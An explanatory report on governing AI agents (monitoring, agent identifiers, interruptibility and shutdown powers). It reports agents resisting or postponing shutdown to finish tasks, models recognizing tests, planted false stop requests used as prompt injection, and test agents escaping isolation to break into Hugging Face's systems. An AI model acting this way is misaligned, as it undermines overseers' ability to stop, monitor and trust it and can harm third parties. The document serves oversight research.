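The paper's first open question about monitoring is how a deployer can verify that a monitor catches mistakes, especially if the monitor is similar to the agent or less intelligent than it. Deployers can now at least test this, because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of their datasets and the code for their score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. However, agents may behave differently when they recognize a test. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test 9.6% of the time.

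The same simulation is also relevant to the second question, what human oversight is still useful alongside a monitor. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as serious, few enough for people to examine each one. It gave milder flags to 13.62% of runs, or more than 7,000. Human review of the serious alerts is useful if the reviewers have the power to act, and OpenAI's internal system pages staff who can stop the work. But people who review only the serious alerts will miss whatever the monitor wrongly rates as mild.

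*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* also raises the question of which behaviors a monitor should look for. Its example is an agent that stores information online and retrieves it in a later session, when the user assumes the agent is starting afresh. OpenAI's monitor covers 11 categories of misbehavior. The company's examples of serious cases include deleting cloud data without approval and uploading private data to unapproved services.

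A broad standard can cover harms that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI, for example, counts behavior as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object. This works only if the monitor recognizes those harms as objectionable.

### Whether seeing amounts to oversight

Shavit and colleagues hope that users who can see what an agent is doing will notice mistakes and intervene. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a record alone can have the opposite effect, because users save time by not watching the agent and then have to find and prove its errors themselves, often too late to change anything. For example, a log may record a flight booking even though nobody first showed the traveler the final fare or cancellation terms.

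Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 documents to see how common this gap is in public descriptions of agents. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Records of what agents did were much easier to find than ways to stop, check or repair those actions.

| Feature | What counted | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|---|
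| Record of actions | A history, event log or similar evidence | 37 |
| Checkpoint | A pause or review before a consequential action | 6 |
| Independent check | A checker separate from the agent, or one using different evidence | 4 |
| Recovery | A way to undo, repair or compensate for an effect | 2 |
| Redress | A way to challenge an action and get a review | 1 |

The audit cannot show how often real products lack these protections, because it covered only public material and companies may have controls they don't describe. Researchers also have little reason to discuss complaints procedures in their papers. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail. One person did the main coding, and no second coder checked it. Many documents fell just short of the standard, with 40 partly describing a checkpoint and 38 partly describing recovery. The audit didn't test whether the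 controls work.

The argument would still hold without the counts. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and people would probably do no better when reviewing a long log of actions already taken.

This criticism applies less to the 2023 paper than to a product that offers only a log, because the paper combines the ledger with reversible actions, human approval for the riskiest actions and the ability to stop the agent. A monitor that can block an action, or alert someone who can, also provides oversight without relying on the user to notice anything.

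The criticism is strongest when the person harmed isn't the user. The paper's ledger is for users, but an agent can cancel another passenger's booking or change a colleague's file. Those people may never see the ledger or know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo would give everyone affected a reference number for the action, the name of the organization responsible and a way to have the action reviewed. An agent identifier could help an affected person find out whom to complain to, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to respond.

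## Tracing an agent to a person and shutting it down

### What an agent identifier records

Some people will deliberately use agents to do harm, and the deployer's precautions won't stop all of them. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a criminal who runs an agent to scam strangers. They hope to deter such users by making it likely that the harm will be traced back to them.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes an agent identifier, a unique label that links one running agent to an accountable person or organization, much as a business registration does for a company. The label's record would name the user and could also list the agent's AI model and any certifications the model has. It could also list the data center and chip the agent runs on, which would help anyone who had to shut the agent down.

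Shavit and colleagues want third parties to be able to demand an agent's identifier before any high-stakes dealing, such as one involving payments or private data, so that they know they can hold a person responsible if something goes wrong. For example, a bank could refuse to transfer money for an agent until it received the identifier.

A digital signature is much harder to forge than a plain label, which is easy to copy. The company that runs the agent keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature for each message the agent sends. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but producing a valid one requires the private key.

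OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests to websites in this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covered 30 agents and found no others that did. The signature proves only that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, so a website would have to ask OpenAI which customer was behind it.

A valid signature also doesn't reveal whether someone has stolen the key or registered under a false name. Shavit and colleagues expect criminals to try hard to cheat the system, as they do with identity checks at banks. Careless users are a problem too. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US agency for technical standards, warns that people often use ordinary, unprotected files to store the keys and tokens that give agents access to services, so anyone who finds the files can get the same access.

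Identifiers don't help victims who never deal with the agent. For example, an agent can help a hacker write the code for a break-in without contacting the company the hacker attacks. Shavit and colleagues ask how else authorities could trace an agent to a person, and suggest following the bank account it uses. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, propose that deployers and the services that agents use keep activity logs, which investigators could consult after an incident. Both methods could work even if the victim never saw an identifier, but they need sensitive records.

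### Building on existing identity systems

The other open question about tracing agents is how to verify their identities in practice. Shavit and colleagues ask whether society could adapt internet certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites.

NIST also wants to build on existing identity standards. In February 2026, its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) outlined a possible project to apply them to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

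In its August post, NIST argues that each agent should have its own identifier and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Many people instead give an agent their own password, which makes it hard to tell whether the person or the agent did something. Companies can already avoid this with standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act for someone without learning their password. Consumer agents are a harder problem because a shop has little control over the agents its customers use and may be unable to tell them from people. Credentials that tie a consumer's agent to its user are still at an early stage of development.

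There is no finished standard for identifying agents yet. NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE) is still taking comments and has not settled the scope of its project, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST staff published a further post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Identifying agents was also a recurring theme at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. After that meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what it would mean for the people they act for.

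### Whether identification should stay optional

Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional and allow anonymity in many circumstances, to limit harmful surveillance of how people use AI. Chan and colleagues explain that this danger is serious because, if agents do much of what people now do themselves, information about an agent is almost as revealing as information about its user. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through a few deployers.

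Chan and colleagues made an early case for identifying AI agents more widely. Regulators could require agents to tell people that they aren't human, and governments could count how often agents work in high-risk settings. An "agent card" would record an agent's model, tools, permissions and user. A regulator investigating a scam could match the identifier on a payment to the agent's card, then ask the deployer to shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues didn't call for immediate adoption, and they would collect more information only where the risk is higher.

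Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented default for disclosing that they are AI. The developers of seven agents published technical details that let websites recognize the agents' traffic, while six agents presented themselves to websites much like an ordinary person using Chrome. These figures come from public documents up to the end of 2025, so some agents may disclose more than their developers have documented. Amazon has already threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's browsing agent, Comet, did not identify itself.

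If identifiers for agents are optional, a bank can demand one only if it knows it is dealing with an agent, so an agent that passes for a person avoids the demand. The bank could instead ask every customer for proof of identity, but then people would lose their anonymity too.

The privacy objection applies mainly to naming the user. A rule could require every agent to identify itself as an agent and to carry a number that only the deployer can match to a customer. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing identifying details only when an investigator shows a compelling need or an independent third party approves. The deployer would still hold a sensitive list of customers, and criminals could avoid the scheme by running downloaded models on their own computers. But a shop or bank would know whom to contact about most agents without learning who their users are.

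### Stopping an agent cleanly

Tracing an agent's user may take days, and the agent can do more damage in the meantime. Shavit and colleagues therefore want users to be able to interrupt an agent at any time. The shutdown can be partial, stopping one kind of action (for example, by withdrawing the agent's access to a bank account), or full, ending all of its work.

Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n had none, even though they run autonomously. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once, so a company with one faulty agent has to interrupt the others too.

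Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems for other people. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, an agent is arranging a meeting of five people, and the user shuts it down after it has sent two invitations. Those two people now expect a meeting that may never happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare a fallback procedure, in this case a script that tells both invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may be off. The script has to be ready before the first invitation goes out, because a stopped agent can't write it. The script is also useful if the agent crashes or loses its internet connection. The action ledger can show which invitations went out.

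The first design question is how to provide fallbacks for everything an agent might do, and whether a second agent could take over when a script is too simple. It could work out how to clean up after a long and unusual task, but if it runs on the same model as the first agent, it may make the same mistake, and an outage could stop both. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues for fallbacks that don't depend on AI. Deployers can also reduce the need for cleanup by reordering the work. The scheduling agent, for example, could find a time that suits all five people before it invites anyone.

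The second design question is how to ensure that an agent starts only sub-agents that the user can also turn off. This is difficult because, as Chan and colleagues noted in 2024, there was no method for determining when an agent had created another one. Their agent card could record whether a user or another agent started each agent. Short-lived credentials, which NIST recommends for other reasons, would also help, because a sub-agent that nobody found would lose its access when its credentials expired.

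Shavit and colleagues also ask when users are responsible for keeping an agent interruptible, and whether users should approve an action only if it has a fallback. Users can't press a stop button that the deployer never built, or judge a fallback that the approval request doesn't show, so the deployer should be responsible first. It makes sense to blame users who ignore a working stop button, or who approve an irreversible action after a clear warning that it has no fallback.

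"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also asks who should be responsible for the harm if nobody can stop an agent. To encourage better controls, it suggests deciding in advance how far developers, deployers and users remain accountable after losing control, but it doesn't say how to divide the blame.

### Whether telling an agent to accept shutdown is enough

Shavit and colleagues say that an agent should not be able to block or tamper with its user's attempt to shut it down. They suggest that developers or deployers make shutting down on request the agent's primary goal, above its assigned task. They also ask how likely agents are to resist shutdown in the near future.

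Researchers have since observed this in tests. According to *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) showed that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues ran a broader experiment in October.

Biyani and colleagues took recordings of agents doing software work, cut each one off partway, added a message telling the agent to stop, and looked at what a model did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, SWE-bench Verified (problems in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks that agents do by typing commands), and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). The six versions of the message ranged from a plain stop request to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The models could check a digital signature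 to confirm that the message came from their operator.

Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Results varied most on Terminal-Bench, where the researchers also ran two other tests. In one, they removed the signature check. In the other, they hid false stop requests in files and data that the agent read, so stopping was the wrong response.

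| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

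One objection is that an agent may reasonably treat a stop request as a prompt injection, because an agent that obeys every such request is easy to sabotage. The results largely support this objection. Without the signature check, Gemini usually stopped when asked but also obeyed most of the false requests, while Fable ignored nearly all the false requests but also many of the ordinary ones. With the check, Fable complied every time on this benchmark. However, the check came with instructions about how to respond to a shutdown, so the signature may not fully explain the improvement.

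Doubt about who sent the message can't explain every failure, because in 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. These cases make up less than 1% of all SWE-chat tests. Some look more like confusion than resistance, since the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone it. In others, the model replied that the task came first or that it had nearly finished. Kimi treated one budget warning as a reason to work faster.

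Another objection is that the tests are artificial and models may recognize them as tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, about the same as transcripts of real use (0.81), while the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. Failures in the more realistic setting suggest that artificial tests don't fully explain the results. The tested models may still have noticed clues that the judges missed, and all the tasks involved software.

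The experiment could also understate the problem. An agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would get a perfect score. The experiment tested only whether models resist shutdown to finish an assigned task, and a model that had acquired harmful goals in training might resist more.

A failure rate of 0.3% is too high for an agent that could do serious damage. Deployers should therefore use the instruction to stop for an orderly shutdown, and have separate software that the agent can't change cut off its access and end its process if it doesn't comply. A signature check would also make the instruction more reliable.

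Shavit and colleagues ask whether an agent should ever be able to prevent its own termination, for example when it is malfunctioning but still helping in a life-threatening emergency. The agent could warn the user what will happen if it stops, ask for confirmation, and then comply. Letting the agent decide when its work is too important to stop would be risky, because models in these tests treated unfinished programming work as too important to stop.

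People may also be unwilling to stop an agent because they depend on it. Shavit and colleagues compare this to the electric grid, which nobody can shut down without severe consequences. They ask how agents might become this entrenched and what the warning signs would be. Chan and colleagues add that a company may keep a faulty agent running because stopping it would give competitors an advantage. Organizations could look for early signs of dependence by turning their agents off on a planned date and seeing whether the work continues.

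### Who may stop someone else's agent

If a user can't or won't stop a harmful agent, Shavit and colleagues want the deployer and the operator of the data center or chips to be able to shut it down. Either could be partly responsible for serious ongoing harm that it could have stopped. Some shutdowns could be automatic, for example after a surge of new jobs from unknown accounts, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far.

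The law gives these companies little guidance. Perez, a law professor, examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully explains how to coordinate a shutdown or when the system may start again. The EU's AI Act calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure in high-risk systems but doesn't specify who may use it or when. The US Congress has passed no general law on stopping AI, and state laws require reports, assessments or disclosures but give no one the power to halt a system.

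Perez also studied 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, what was missing was mostly technical. For economic and informational harms, it was mostly legal or institutional. These results are rough because two language models classified the incidents. Still, they suggest that new legal powers won't help much with agents until deployers build better ways to stop them.

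Giving more people the power to stop something doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man who became trapped in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. This is a reason to give particular companies a duty to act and not just the ability, as Shavit and colleagues suggest.

An affected company can sometimes stop an intrusion by AI agents by itself, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. As Perez recounts, they found a way to communicate and got out onto the internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI's statement of July 21 credited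 Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the activity. Later investigations replaced OpenAI's first account, which described a single system going astray, but did not change the finding that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

Hugging Face could defend its own systems without any special power over OpenAI's agents. This kind of stop is the easiest to justify because it doesn't interfere with what the agent does elsewhere, but that also means it may leave the agent free to attack someone else. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. With a working identifier, Hugging Face would have known whom to contact, though agents that escape from a test are unlikely to carry one.

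Broader powers can do more damage. Shavit and colleagues feared that someone could abuse them to police harmless or low-stakes uses, and asked what restrictions would prevent this. A US government order in June 2026 shows how broad a shutdown can become, though it concerned access to models rather than a particular agent. According to Perez, the government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because there was a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access to Fable returned on July 1, nearly three weeks later. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that no one had shown any harm and that the order didn't come from a clear legal process.

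Perez would require companies to maintain a shutdown mechanism at every point where they can halt an agent. In an emergency, authorities could order the companies that run the infrastructure to shut agents down, and they would have access to the evidence needed to justify the order. This emergency power is the part of the proposal most open to abuse. It would be safer if each order had to identify a specific agent or account where possible, expire quickly, and state what would allow the agent to restart. Users should also be able to challenge a shutdown. Chan and colleagues suggest letting them request a human review when a deployer interferes with their agent.

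Deployers and data centers still have to decide what to record so that they can recognize a harmful agent without spying on everyone else. Shavit and colleagues suggest recording agent identifiers and roughly what jobs are running. Chan and colleagues point out that a deployer can check activity as it happens without storing it, and that outsiders can often work from totals or from records without names. For example, a data center could notice that one customer has suddenly started thousands of agents, without the data center reading what any of them write. It could then alert the deployer, who knows more about what the agents are doing and can stop the faulty ones without shutting down the rest.
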